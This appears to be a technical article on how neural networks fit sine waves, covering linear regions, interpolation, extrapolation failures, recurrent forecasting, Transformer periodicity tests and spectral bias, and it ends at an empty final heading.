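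Approximating a sine to within an error of ε takes about 1.2/√ε linear pieces per wave, so 1,024 waves with an error of one millionth take about 1.2 million pieces. A network with one hidden layer needs that many units. The minimum falls to about 1,100 units per layer with two hidden layers, just over 100 with three, and 16 with five. These are lower limits, and the networks that reach this accuracy may have to be larger. Most of the savings come from the first few extra layers, so a network can benefit without being extremely deep.

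### How many pieces random and trained networks have

In theory, then, ReLU networks can approximate sine efficiently. The constructions that show this use hand-chosen weights, however, and training starts from random ones.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, calculated the average number of straight pieces in a ReLU network with random weights and biases. For a network with one input, the average number of pieces on an interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length times the number of units, regardless of depth. In the folding network, by contrast, every layer doubles the number of pieces.

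Folding requires coordinated weights and biases. A unit adds a kink wherever its total input crosses zero. To add a kink on each of 1,000 existing pieces, that input has to swing up and down and cross zero on all 1,000 swings. With ordinary random weights, the input changes at a moderate rate, so it can't make many large swings over a bounded interval. If the swings are small, a random bias is unlikely to put the zero level inside all of them. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of kinks, whichever layer it is in.

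Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks of several shapes to recognise handwritten digits, and during training they counted the pieces along straight lines through the space of images. At the start, the number of pieces was close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data, even though the networks reached 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. When they added small random noise to the weights and biases of a hand-built sawtooth network, most of its pieces disappeared.

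Recognising digits may not require many pieces, so this alone does not show that training cannot create them. A second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), tests networks that must memorise corrupted or random data, where extra pieces should help. The number of regions, the equivalent of pieces for several inputs, still stayed comparable to its initial value. The proof for random weights does not guarantee this for trained networks, because it assumes limits on slopes and on how concentrated the biases are, and training could break those limits. The evidence for trained networks is experimental, and it comes from classification, not from fitting waves.

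*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports the same pattern for higher-dimensional inputs, and in some of the experiments shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones. In practice, a deep ReLU network seems to have about as many pieces as a network with one hidden layer and the same total number of units. The one-layer network sizes in the previous section are therefore a better guide than the theorem for cosine to what a trained network can fit.

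Having too few pieces matters most when there are many more waves than units. A ReLU network of the size that Powell and colleagues trained has 2,560 hidden units. In theory it could make about 36 trillion pieces, though with random weights it would average at most a few thousand. Even a few hundred would be plenty for 17 waves. Losing the extra pieces that depth makes possible explains why training does not fit a million waves with 70 units, but not why it fails at 17 waves.

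### Simple to describe, rare at random

Some researchers have suggested that neural networks favour simple functions, meaning those with a short description. A sawtooth with infinitely many teeth is a difficult case for this idea. It has a short formula, |x − ⌊x⌋ − ½|, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number, but it is hard for ReLU networks to learn. Holmes (2023) argued in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks* that the behaviour of networks is better described by a geometric measure of simplicity, based on the number and position of a function's kinks.

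Holmes worked out where the kinks fall in a network with one hidden layer. If each input weight and bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between −T and T, half the kinks on average land between −1 and 1, whatever T is. For r above 1, the average share that lands further than r from zero is 1/(2r).

When a hidden layer of 512 such units is used to fit ten waves of sin(x), from −10π to 10π, about 256 kinks land between −1 and 1, which is less than a third of one wave. The outermost wave at each end gets about one kink, but following it takes two. If the input weights are instead drawn together as a random vector of limited length, kinks are scarce near the centre as well, and a layer of 10,000 units has only about 80 between −1 and 1.

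Rescaling the inputs to run from −1 to 1 helps place the kinks, because Holmes's uniform weights spread them evenly over that range. But a wave also needs slopes that alternate. At each kink, the slope increases or decreases depending on the sign of that unit's output weight. If both signs are equally likely, the chance that 20 kinks alternate in the right order is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. The sizes of the slope changes have to match too.

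Training can change signs and sizes, so a small probability at initialization does not prove that gradient descent will fail. Holmes's calculation uses no training data. It relies on the heuristic that a trained network resembles a random network that happens to fit the data, which would mean that rare functions stay rare unless the data require them.

### Forcing the network to fold

If weights that fold the input exist but training doesn't find them, one remedy is to restrict the network to weights that fold. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, pointed out that gradient descent can't directly increase the number of pieces. They rewrote a network with four units per layer so that its adjustable constants are the positions of the hats' peaks. For any peak positions between 0 and 1, d layers produce 2^d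 pieces. The output is a weighted sum of the sawtooths from all the layers. Yarotsky's squaring network has the same form, with every peak at ½.

Milkert and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on convex functions of one input, using 30 networks of each type. The forced networks had errors several orders of magnitude smaller than networks of the same size with standard random weights. Ordinary training of the raw weights could then continue from the solution found in this phase. The comparison is good evidence that standard training leaves much of a small network's capacity unused. It did not test sine waves, because the basic method only covers functions that bend in one direction, and the extension to other functions is preliminary.

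The networks that represent sine with few parameters are narrow and deep, which is part of why they are hard to train. Hanin and Rolnick note that signals passing through a random network become numerically unstable unless the sum of 1/width over its layers is small. This sum is about 0.01 for five layers of 512 units, but 5 for ten folding layers of two units. Narrow layers are also more likely to start with all their units outputting zero, which blocks all information about the input.

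Some proofs cover training as well as approximation. Jiao and colleagues review guarantees for networks built from many parallel subnetworks and trained with a modified form of gradient descent to fit smooth functions. For ordinary trained networks, Elbrächter and colleagues call it a major open problem to understand how the number of pieces grows and how this limits what the networks can approximate.

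## What trained networks do between and beyond the data points

A network can fit a sine wave closely at its training points without having learned that the wave repeats. Such a fit is usually compared to a printed sine table, which lists values at chosen inputs so that readers can estimate values in between from the neighbouring entries. In a table-like fit, the network's output passes close to the training values and connects them, so the output at any input depends almost entirely on the nearest few training points. The fit does not include the rule sin(x + 2π) = sin(x).

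The comparison is exact for some networks, roughly right for many and wrong for a few.

### Joining the dots

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) worked out, in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, which function a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes when it fits the data with the smallest possible weights. They measured weight size as half the sum of the squared weights, excluding biases.

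A unit v·max(0, wx + b) changes the slope of the output by |vw| at its kink. Doubling w and b and halving v gives the same output, so many weights produce the same kink. Among these, the penalty (v² + w²)/2 is smallest when |v| = |w|, where it equals |vw|. The smallest total penalty for a network that represents a function f is therefore the total change in f's slope, ∫|f″(x)| dx. (The full formula also involves the slopes at the two far ends, but that term is smaller when the target is a whole wave or more.) The slope of sin(x) goes from 1 to −1 and back during each wave, so each wave adds about 4 to the penalty.

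When the output has to pass through a set of samples, its average slope between two neighbouring samples is the slope of the straight line joining them, so its slope must equal or cross that value somewhere in between. From one pair of samples to the next, the slope must therefore change by at least the difference between the slopes of the two lines. Joining the samples with straight lines changes the slope by exactly this minimum, so no network that passes through them has smaller weights. This holds when the network has at least as many hidden units as training points.

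Different curves through the same points can have the same weight penalty. Bending gradually adds the same penalty as bending at a single kink, provided the slope changes in only one direction, so a rounded arch over the crest of a sine has no higher a penalty than a flat-topped one. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, with a small penalty on the weights. Both reached the minimum penalty, but their curves were visibly different.

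The initial weights also affect the curve. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied wide networks of the same type, without a weight penalty. The gradient for a unit's input weight w and bias b is proportional to its output weight v, and the gradient for v is proportional to the unit's output, which grows with w and b. If v starts out tiny compared with w and b, training changes v quickly and hardly moves the kink, but the kink does move if v starts out much larger. The difference v² − w² − b² stays constant during training when the steps are very small, so each unit keeps its initial behavior.

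When the kinks stay fixed during training, the network fits the data by adjusting many small slope changes, and gradient descent keeps the sum of their squares as small as possible. This favors spreading a change in slope over many kinks, because one change of size s adds s² to the sum, while ten changes of size s/10 add only s²/10 together. If there are very many kinks and they are evenly spread, the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that meet at the samples. When the kinks move, they gather at the samples, and the fit approaches straight lines between them. Williams and colleagues showed this transition on a sinusoid by changing only the relative size of the starting weights.

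*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) reports that the fit is a smooth cubic spline when the network's kinks (the points where its slope changes) stay nearly fixed during training. When the kinks move moderately, they concentrate near the data and the curve comes close to straight-line interpolation.

Straight-line and cubic-spline interpolation both behave much like a lookup table, because the output at any point depends mostly on nearby samples. With straight lines, the output between two samples depends only on those two. With a cubic spline on evenly spaced samples, every sample affects the whole curve, but its influence shrinks by a factof about 3.7 with each sample interval further away.

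### How many samples a table needs

The broken line from the proof for one hidden layer needs 23 units per wave to reach an error of 0.01. Each kink sits at a sample, so it also needs 23 samples per wave. A cubic spline needs far fewer, because its error shrinks with the fourth power of the sample spacing, while the broken line's error shrinks with the square.

| Largest error between samples | Samples per wave, straight lines | Samples per wave, cubic spline |
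|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 71 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 223 | 15 |

Fitting ten waves to within an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 230 samples with straight lines and about 50 with a cubic spline. Powell and colleagues had about 400 samples per wave. If these were evenly spaced, joining them with straight lines would leave an error of at most 0.00003. Their network did no better than a flat line, so it didn't fit the waves even as well as a table of the samples would.

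With too few samples, the data do not determine which wave produced them. For example, eight evenly spaced samples between 0 and 2π lie at xⱼ = 2πj/8. Then sin(9xⱼ) = sin(xⱼ + 2πj) = sin(xⱼ), so waves of frequency 9 and frequency 1 have the same values at every sample. Any method that joins these samples smoothly will produce the frequency-1 wave.

### Trained networks measured against a table

The spline results describe idealised training, with very many units or a perfect minimum. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary small ReLU networks of eight widths on samples of x², three times each, and counted the straight pieces each network used. Each network's error was 1.3 to 14.9 times that of the best possible fit with the same number of pieces. In 23 of the 24 runs, it was also larger than the error from joining evenly spaced points on the curve,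 which, as derived earlier, is twice the error of the best fit.

In the same paper, a network with twelve hidden units had to convert an angle into the corresponding point on a circle of radius 1, which amounts to learning one wave of a sine and one of a cosine. Its output was a polygon with twelve corners, whose distance from the center was wrong by up to 0.08. For a regular twelve-sided polygon with its corners on the circle, the error is at most 0.034.

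Even a small network often has enough kinks, and more data helped these networks mainly by improving where training placed the kinks. With twelve units, increasing the number of samples of x² from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052 but raised the number of kinks in use only from 10 to 12.

### When the curve between samples is not a table

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, give an example of a network that fits every sample and is still far worse than a table. The inputs lie on a circle, and the network receives each angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). The network has no biases, so each ReLU unit computes a multiple of max(0, cos(θ − φ)), where φ is the direction of its weights. The Fourier series of this function contains only a constant, frequency 1 and the even frequencies, so sums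 of such units can't contain frequency 3.

A network without biases, with 2,000 random hidden units and trained output weights, learned cos(3θ) from 51 points, or 17 samples per wave. It matched every sample by combining even frequencies, but its curve between the samples was wrong. Straight lines between the same samples would be off by less than 0.02. Zero training error therefore does not guarantee even reasonable interpolation. Adding biases removes this particular problem.

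In the other example, Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on data with a wide gap and plotted its output. The network bridged the gap with a slow wave, whereas a linear spline would have crossed it in a straight line and a cubic spline with as little bending as the points on either side allow. A more direct path would have been fairly smooth, but its Fourier series would have contained some high frequencies, while the curve the network learned was almost purely low-frequency.

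In this case the output inside the gap depended on a pattern the network had fitted to all the data, not only on the nearest samples. The comparison with a table leaves this out. The paper calls the example rather extreme, and it is a single plotted fit, so it shows that a network can behave differently from a table but not how often this happens. It also doesn't show that the network had found a rule, because a slow wave that fits the available points may or may not match the missing data.

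### Beyond the last kink

Far enough outside the training range, the output of every ReLU network with one input is a straight line, whatever its width, depth or training, because the network has finitely many kinks and is linear after the last one.

Beyond its last kink, the network's output is a straight line, which can change sign only once. To stay less than 1 away from sin(x), the output must be positive at every crest and negative at every trough. Crests and troughs alternate at intervals of π, so a straight line can't stay within that distance at three of them in a row. Every stretch of length 3π contains three consecutive crests and troughs, so the error reaches at least 1 within one and a half periods of the last kink.

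No ReLU network approximates sine over the whole number line with a smaller worst-case error than a network that outputs zero everywhere. If a ReLU network's final linear piece has any slope, the error grows without limit.

Robin, Scaman and Lelarge (2022) state a related result in *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks*, that constants are the only periodic functions a ReLU network can compute exactly. They point out that this need not matter in practice, since a network could still approximate a periodic function well for many periods beyond the data. The proof above also allows this, because it starts from the last kink, which can lie beyond the last training point.

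Training does not push a ReLU network to continue a sine beyond the training range. Continuing it for k more waves takes about 2k more kinks in the output, with the right positions and sizes, and there are no training points there to determine them. In a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent never changes a unit that switches on only to the right of all the data, so the unit's contribution there depends only on its random starting weights.

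Any change of slope after the last sample requires larger weights without improving the fit, so the network that fits the samples with the smallest weights continues along the line through the last two samples. For ten waves of sin(x) from 0 to 20π, sampled 23 times per wave, that line has a slope of 0.99. One wave later, at 22π, the network outputs about 6.2, while the sine is 0.

### The general theorems, and how soon they apply

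Ziyin and colleagues proved that, far from the origin, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line and a tanh network's output approaches a constant. This holds for any number of inputs and layers. With several inputs, it holds along each direction u from the origin, where the input is zu and z grows.

The proof for ReLU goes layer by layer. Along the ray, the total going into each first-layer unit is a linear function of z, so it eventually keeps the same sign. From then on, each unit either outputs zero or passes its total on unchanged. The second layer therefore also receives linear functions of z, and the argument repeats. In a tanh network, the first-layer totals go to plus or minus infinity, so the units' outputs approach 1 or −1, except that a unit whose weights are at right angles to u has a constant output. All later layers then receive nearly constant inputs and produce nearly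 constant outputs.

Like a sloping line, a constant c fails to continue the sine, because its error is |1 − c| at the crests and |1 + c| at the troughs, and at least one of these is 1 or more. The proofs use only the activation function's behaviour far from zero, so they also apply to most variants of ReLU, including Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and Swish, a smoothed version.

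Far out, a network can behave differently from its individual units. A unit with the activation function GELU, another smoothed ReLU, is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network diverged on both sides. Units with positive and negative input weights grow in opposite directions, so a network normally has some units growing on each side.

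These theorems describe a network's behavior far from the origin, but not how quickly the network approaches it. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a rate for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with tiny steps. At distance t from the origin, the slope of the network's output differs from its final value by an amount proportional to 1/t. This rate is plausible because the share of kinks further out than t also falls in proportion to 1/t, as in Holmes's calculation.

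The bound applies to an idealised network, so Xu and colleagues also trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in every case, so the outputs became linear almost as soon as the data ended. The networks failed to extrapolate a cosine, a quadratic and a square root.

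The same networks did extrapolate linear functions when the training data covered every direction from the origin. ReLU networks continue in a straight line beyond the training data, which is correct when the target is linear.

### Experiments outside the range

Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on four targets: x, tanh(x), sin(x) and x². The training data came from the interval from −5 to 5, excluding the region between −1 and 1, and each result summarises 21 independent runs. On the sine, ReLU and tanh networks both fitted the training points. Beyond the training range, the ReLU networks' outputs diverged towards plus or minus infinity and the tanh networks' outputs levelled off.

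The gap in the middle is a weak test because sin(x) is nearly straight between −1 and 1. A straight line across it is never more than 0.06 from the true curve, so a table with linear interpolation does well there too. The training range also covers only 1.6 periods, so it is unclear what a learner could reasonably have inferred from it.

Robin and colleagues give a condition under which the data determine a periodic function. If the function is continuous and the data cover at least two of its periods without gaps, then no other continuous function with a period of at most half the range fits them. To see why, suppose that f has period s, g has period t, the two agree from 0 to R, and s + t is at most R. For any x between 0 and s, the point x + t still lies in the range, so f(x + t) = g(x + t) = g(x) = f(x). Because f repeats every s, this holds for all x, so f also has period t. Since f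 and g agree over one full period t, they are identical.

This uniqueness depends on assuming the function is periodic. The training error does not include this assumption, and infinitely many non-periodic functions fit the training data equally well.

In their own experiment, the target was a cosine with period π, and the network was trained on 1,000 samples between 0 and 10, a little over three periods. These samples were enough to determine the wave for a learner that assumed periodicity. The ReLU network fitted the wave well inside this range but continued it as a straight line, failing within one period of the edge. So the failure in Ziyin and colleagues' experiment can't simply be due to too little data, since it also occurs when the data are sufficient.

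The same problem occurs with real measurements. Ziyin and colleagues fitted networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to 25 irregularly timed readings of one person's body temperature, taken over ten days. All the readings were between 35.5 and 37.5 °C, but both the ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C, a high fever, for a point twenty days after the last reading.

### Forecasting from recent values

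A network can continue a sine wave without any of these difficulties if its input is the recent past instead of the time. Any three evenly spaced values of a sine satisfy

sin(x + h) = 2cos(h)·sin(x) − sin(x − h).

Each value of an evenly sampled sine wave is a fixed linear combination of the previous two, so a single linear unit with two inputs can predict the next value exactly. To forecast further ahead, the unit takes its own prediction as the latest value and repeats the step. However far ahead it forecasts, its inputs stay between −1 and 1, the range of the training data, so it is interpolating in its inputs even though it is extrapolating in time.

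The weakness is that errors accumulate. With 100 samples per wave, the coefficient 2cos(h) should be 1.99605. If training gives 1.99595 instead, the forecast sine has a frequency 1.3 per cent too high and is half a wave out of step after about 40 waves. An error in the other coefficient changes the wave's height. If that coefficient is −0.999 instead of −1, the wave loses about 5 per cent of its height with every repetition.

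Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, compared the two ways of posing the problem using a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence one value at a time and keeps an internal state. When its input was the time, the GRU recovered a noisy signal inside the training range, from −5π to 5π, but failed outside it even with noise-free training data. When it forecast from its own recent outputs after training on 0 to 12π, it continued the signal fairly well towards 23π but gradually lost it.

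A larger benchmark used periodic signals built from sines, square waves, sawtooths and similar forms. The networks trained on ten periods at 100 samples per period and had to predict five more periods on each side. Recurrent networks that saw the last seven values had mean squared errors of 0.071 to 0.081. The best feedforward network, which took time as its input and used sine activations, had an error of 0.209. This comparison is as much between tasks as between architectures, because only the recurrent networks could use recent values.

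The most common fault was a constant error in frequency, as in the worked example. Belcak and Wattenhofer estimated its effect by stretching or squeezing each forecast in time by up to 5 per cent and keeping the best match. This reduced the GRU's distance-weighted error score from 0.072 to 0.061. Most of the error therefore had other causes, such as a distorted shape, a shrinking height, or a drift of more than 5 per cent. They also found that recurrent forecasts break down when the immediate past does not reliably predict what comes next.

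### Transformers

The Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, processes a sequence of symbols called tokens and can relate each one to those before it, so either version of the problem can arise. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both.

In one experiment, a Transformer was trained to output sin(x) from x written as a string of digits, such as +3.1415926. The training inputs ranged from −3π to 3π, which is three full waves, and the model failed outside that range. Writing x as digits did not change the nature of the task, because the model still received a position and no preceding values of the sine.

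Results were better on repeating sequences. The model was given more than two cycles of a repeating string of digits and had to continue it. It was trained on cycles of 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 digits. A Transformer with rotary position embedding, which encodes how far apart two tokens are, remained accurate on cycles of 7 and lost some accuracy on cycles of 2, 3, 11 and 12. A version that encoded each token's absolute position did much worse on cycles of 7. The distance between tokens is useful here because continuing the sequence only requires copying the token one cycle back.

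The main experiment added two repeating sequences term by term and kept only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 repeated plus 1, 2 repeated gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. The training set had 50,000 examples with periods from 4 to 14. The researchers held out the combinations in which both periods lay between 8 and 11, and they also tested periods outside the training range. The table shows the percentage of digits that Transformers of different depths got right. Random guessing would get about 10 per cent.

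| Layers | Combinations seen in training | Held-out combinations | Periods outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 22.6 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 36.4 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 32.7 |

The three-layer model had nearly learned the combinations it saw in training but, like a table with missing entries, scored far lower on a new combination of two familiar periods. Adding layers helped considerably with held-out combinations and much less with new periods. With denser data, the difference was even larger. When Liu and colleagues narrowed the range of periods and held out only two combinations, accuracy on those combinations rose from 29.8 to 56.5 per cent, while accuracy outside the range barely changed, at 22.7 per cent. In a second task, which combined the sequences by circular convolution, a kind of repeated multiplication and addition, accuracy was 80.6 per cent on familiar combinations,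 15.9 per cent on held-out ones and 17.8 per cent outside the range.

Two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, had a smaller gap between their scores on familiar and unfamiliar periods. RWKV scored 64.4, 62.6 and 60.4 per cent. But it had not fitted the training data well, so its similar scores are not good evidence that it had found the rule.

The paper also offers a proof that Transformers can't represent such combined rules. The proof covers only what rotary position embedding encodes and leaves out self-attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, so it doesn't show that a complete Transformer can't represent them. The gains from three to seven layers are also a reason for some caution about calling the limit architectural. The experiments are better evidence, but they show only what small models learned from one training set.

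Liu and colleagues trained models with three to seven layers on only these tasks and had them produce the answer directly, without written step-by-step reasoning, external memory or tools. A large language model that can subtract multiples of 2π in writing, or run a program that computes the sine, faces a much easier problem, so the results don't settle how frontier systems handle periodic functions. But switching from a feedforward network to a Transformer was not enough to make a model trained on three waves of sin(x) continue with a fourth.

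## Spectral bias and how it is measured

Spectral bias is a claim about what a network learns first and how quickly. When gradient descent trains a network on a target that mixes slow and fast waves, the slow waves usually appear in the output first. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example sin(x) + sin(2x). Early in training, the network's output is close to sin(x) alone, and the sin(2x) wave appears later.

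*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) contains a more formal version. The difference between the network's function after t training steps and the function it is heading towards has the form

α₁(t)·φ₁ + α₂(t)·φ₂ + α₃(t)·φ₃ + …,

where the φ's are fixed functions, such as sines and cosines, ordered from slowly to quickly varying. Spectral bias means that the coefficient αᵢ(t) shrinks faster when i is small.

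### How it differs from related claims

Spectral bias means that high frequencies take longer to learn, but it does not limit what a network can represent. Weights that fit every frequency may exist, and training may eventually reach them.

Spectral bias is also narrower than a preference for simple functions. Earlier experiments by Arpit and colleagues found that deep networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and spectral bias is one way to make that idea precise. But a function with a short description can still vary quickly. The parity function, for example, is the product of inputs that are each 1 or −1, and its output flips whenever any single input flips. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2022) point out in *Overview frequency principle/spectral bias in deep learning* that networks can fit examples of this function almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

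Spectral bias concerns the error inside the training range, so failure to extrapolate is a separate problem. For example, Robin and colleagues trained a network on a cosine, and it fitted the cosine well inside that range but failed just outside it.

### The first experiments

Two groups independently reported the effect in mid-2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) gave it its usual name in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to fit a sum of ten sines on the interval from 0 to 1, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, each shifted sideways by a random amount. The network trained on 200 evenly spaced points for 80,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step used all 200 points, so random selection of training data could not affect the result.

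Every 100 steps, they computed the Fourier transform of the network's output and divided the height of each of the ten waves by its height in the target. The ratio is 0 if the wave is missing and 1 if it has its full height. On average over ten runs, the low frequencies reached full height first.

The network learned low frequencies first even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. Rahaman and colleagues tested this because gradient descent reduces the squared error, so it might learn tall waves before short ones, whatever their frequency. They repeated the experiment with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. The fastest wave now contributed 100 times as much to the squared error as the slowest, but the network still learned the low frequencies first. The network was also large enough to fit the high frequencies, so its size can't explain the delay.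 Joining 200 samples with straight lines takes 199 ReLU units, and the first layer alone had 256.

The measurement compares only the heights of the waves, so it misses errors in their sideways shift. It also uses only the training points, four per wave at frequency 50, so it does not show what the curve did between them.

Rahaman and colleagues also tested how much small weight changes damage the learned waves. They trained the network to convergence on nine equally tall sines with frequencies from 10 to 50, then moved all the weights a small distance in a random direction. Over 100 such directions, the high-frequency sines lost much more of their height than the low-frequency ones. High-frequency waves seem to need finely tuned weights, which fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that small random noise destroys most of a hand-built sawtooth. The test was done on a trained network, so it does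 not measure the order of learning. But if few settings of the weights produce a high-frequency wave, training plausibly takes longer to find one.

A further experiment extended the finding to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The network had to tell two digits apart, with targets of 0 and 1. Noise in the form of a wave, β·sin(k·‖x‖), was added to each target, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image treated as a list of 784 numbers. The network's answers on other images were then compared with the clean targets. Low-frequency noise hurt the results because the network fitted it readily along with the digits. With high-frequency noise, the error on clean targets fell early in training and rose again later, as the network began to fit the noise. At the highest frequency, increasing the noise's amplitude β barely changed the best score. Because the waves were artificial,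 the experiment shows that networks are slow to fit high-frequency waves over real images, but it does not show that recognising digits involves such waves.

The other group called the effect the frequency principle. Its leader, Zhi-Qin John Xu, is not the Xu of the extrapolation experiments in the previous section. In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) rounded sin(x) + 2sin(3x) + 3sin(5x) to the nearest even number, which turns the curve into a staircase. They trained a tanh network with four hidden layers on 600 points of this function between −10 and 10. The network fitted the main frequencies from lowest to highest, even though the sin(5x) term had the largest amplitude. They saw the same order with ReLU units, with one to tens of hidden layers, and with three training algorithms.

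The order in which the network learned frequencies depended on its starting weights. When Xu, Zhang and Xiao drew these weights from a distribution with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 0.1, the output fluctuated strongly before training began and the order was hard to see. The network still fitted the training points, but its output kept fluctuating between them.

Some step-by-step methods remove high-frequency error first. Xu and colleagues used both a neural network and the classical Jacobi method to solve for a curve whose second derivative was a given sum of four sines. The Jacobi method repeatedly recalculates the value at each grid point from its neighbours. It removed the high-frequency error first, while the network removed the low-frequency error first. Training a network for a while and then passing its output to the Jacobi method reduced the error faster than either alone.

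Changing the training task can also reverse the order in which a network learns frequencies. Xu, Zhang and Luo added a penalty for errors in the slope of the output, and the high frequencies then converged much faster. The slope of sin(kx) is k·cos(kx), so this penalty counts an error at frequency k about k² times as heavily. The usual order also disappeared when they used an activation function shaped like a very narrow bump. Spectral bias is therefore a tendency under common settings.

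### Measuring the error with one input

For a network with one input variable, the usual way to measure spectral bias is to compute the Fourier transform of the error at intervals during training. Suppose the target is sin(x) + sin(5x) and the network currently outputs 0.9·sin(x) + 0.4·sin(5x).

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the target | 1 | 1 |
| Height in the output | 0.9 | 0.4 |
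| Relative error | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Contribution to the mean squared error | 0.005 | 0.18 |

The mean squared error is 0.185, and about 97 per cent of it lies at frequency 5. The total alone would not reveal this.

The relative error matters most when the high-frequency waves have small amplitudes. If the target is sin(x) + 0.1·sin(5x), a network that misses the second wave completely has a mean squared error of only 0.005, about 1 per cent of the target's variance. Training looks almost finished, but the relative error at frequency 5 is still 1. High-frequency errors can persist in this way after the total error has levelled off, which is a common pattern according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026). *CFNN* (2026) therefore divides the power of the error at each frequency by the power of the target there. This division becomes unreliable at frequencies that the target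 hardly contains, so Xu, Zhang and Xiao tracked only the peaks of the target's spectrum.

Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, reduce the comparison to one number. They choose a cutoff frequency that splits the target's variance into equal halves, measure the error below it (E_low) and above it (E_high), and define

SB = (E_high − E_low)/(E_high + E_low).

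A score of 0 means that the low-frequency and high-frequency errors are equal, and a score near 1 means that almost all the remaining error is at high frequencies. The example in the table scores 0.95. For a ReLU network trained on a rapidly oscillating function of one input, Kiessling and Thor measured about 0.7 throughout training, so about 85 per cent of the error lay above the cutoff. When a network learned the colours of a photograph from the pixel coordinates, the score was above 0.8 for most of the training.

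A steady score of 0.7 means that the two errors kept the same ratio, so after an early lead the low frequencies were no longer improving proportionally faster than the high ones. Kiessling and Thor note that the score applies to any method of fitting a function. A cubic spline through too few samples would miss the high frequencies and score high without any training, so a high score at the end of training doesn't by itself show that gradient descent caused the error.

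### Measuring it with many inputs

In image classification, "frequency" has two meanings. Image frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a sharp edge has high image frequencies. Response frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as the image changes. Claims about spectral bias in classifiers concern response frequency.

A direct Fourier transform is impossible on MNIST because testing just two frequencies for each of the 784 pixels would require 2^784 combinations, a number with 237 digits. Xu and colleagues used two substitutes. One reduces each image to a single number, its position along the direction in which the images vary most, and computes an ordinary Fourier transform along that line. This shows individual frequencies, but only in that direction.

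The other method blurs the labels by replacing each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images. This average is the low-frequency part of the target, and the remainder is the high-frequency part. Splitting the network's outputs the same way gives a relative error for each part. The low-frequency error fell faster in all three cases tested: a tanh network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

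Rahaman and colleagues replaced sines with functions computed from the data. They measured the similarity of every pair of MNIST images with a formula that decreases with distance, then computed the eigenfunctions of the resulting table, each of which assigns a value to every image. The leading eigenfunctions vary slowly between similar images and later ones vary faster, so their order can stand in for frequency. The network again fitted the leading ones first.

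Measurements of spectral bias also depend on how the inputs are arranged. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network on points from a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The target was a sum of waves along the curve, with frequencies up to 200. The more petals the flower had, the faster the network learned the high frequencies. This can happen because a function that changes slowly across the plane can change quickly along a winding curve.

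*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) applied the noise test to modern convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The networks fitted the slowest waves almost immediately but had not fitted the fastest ones after 250 passes through the data. Wider networks fitted a given frequency more readily. Because the noise test alters the training labels and requires training a new network for every frequency, the paper also introduced a test for networks that are already trained. This test gradually blends one image into another, records the network's output at each step and computes the Fourier transform of those outputs.

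During training on CIFAR-10, the networks' output varied increasingly fast along paths between images of different classes and increasingly slowly along paths within a class. Better-performing networks had a larger gap between the two. So training does not simply add high frequencies everywhere in the learned function. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the frequency within classes fell for one family of networks and rose for another. This test measures how fast the output varies but does not compare it with a target's low and high frequencies, so it is weaker evidence about the order of learning than the noise test.

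### Measurements in working systems

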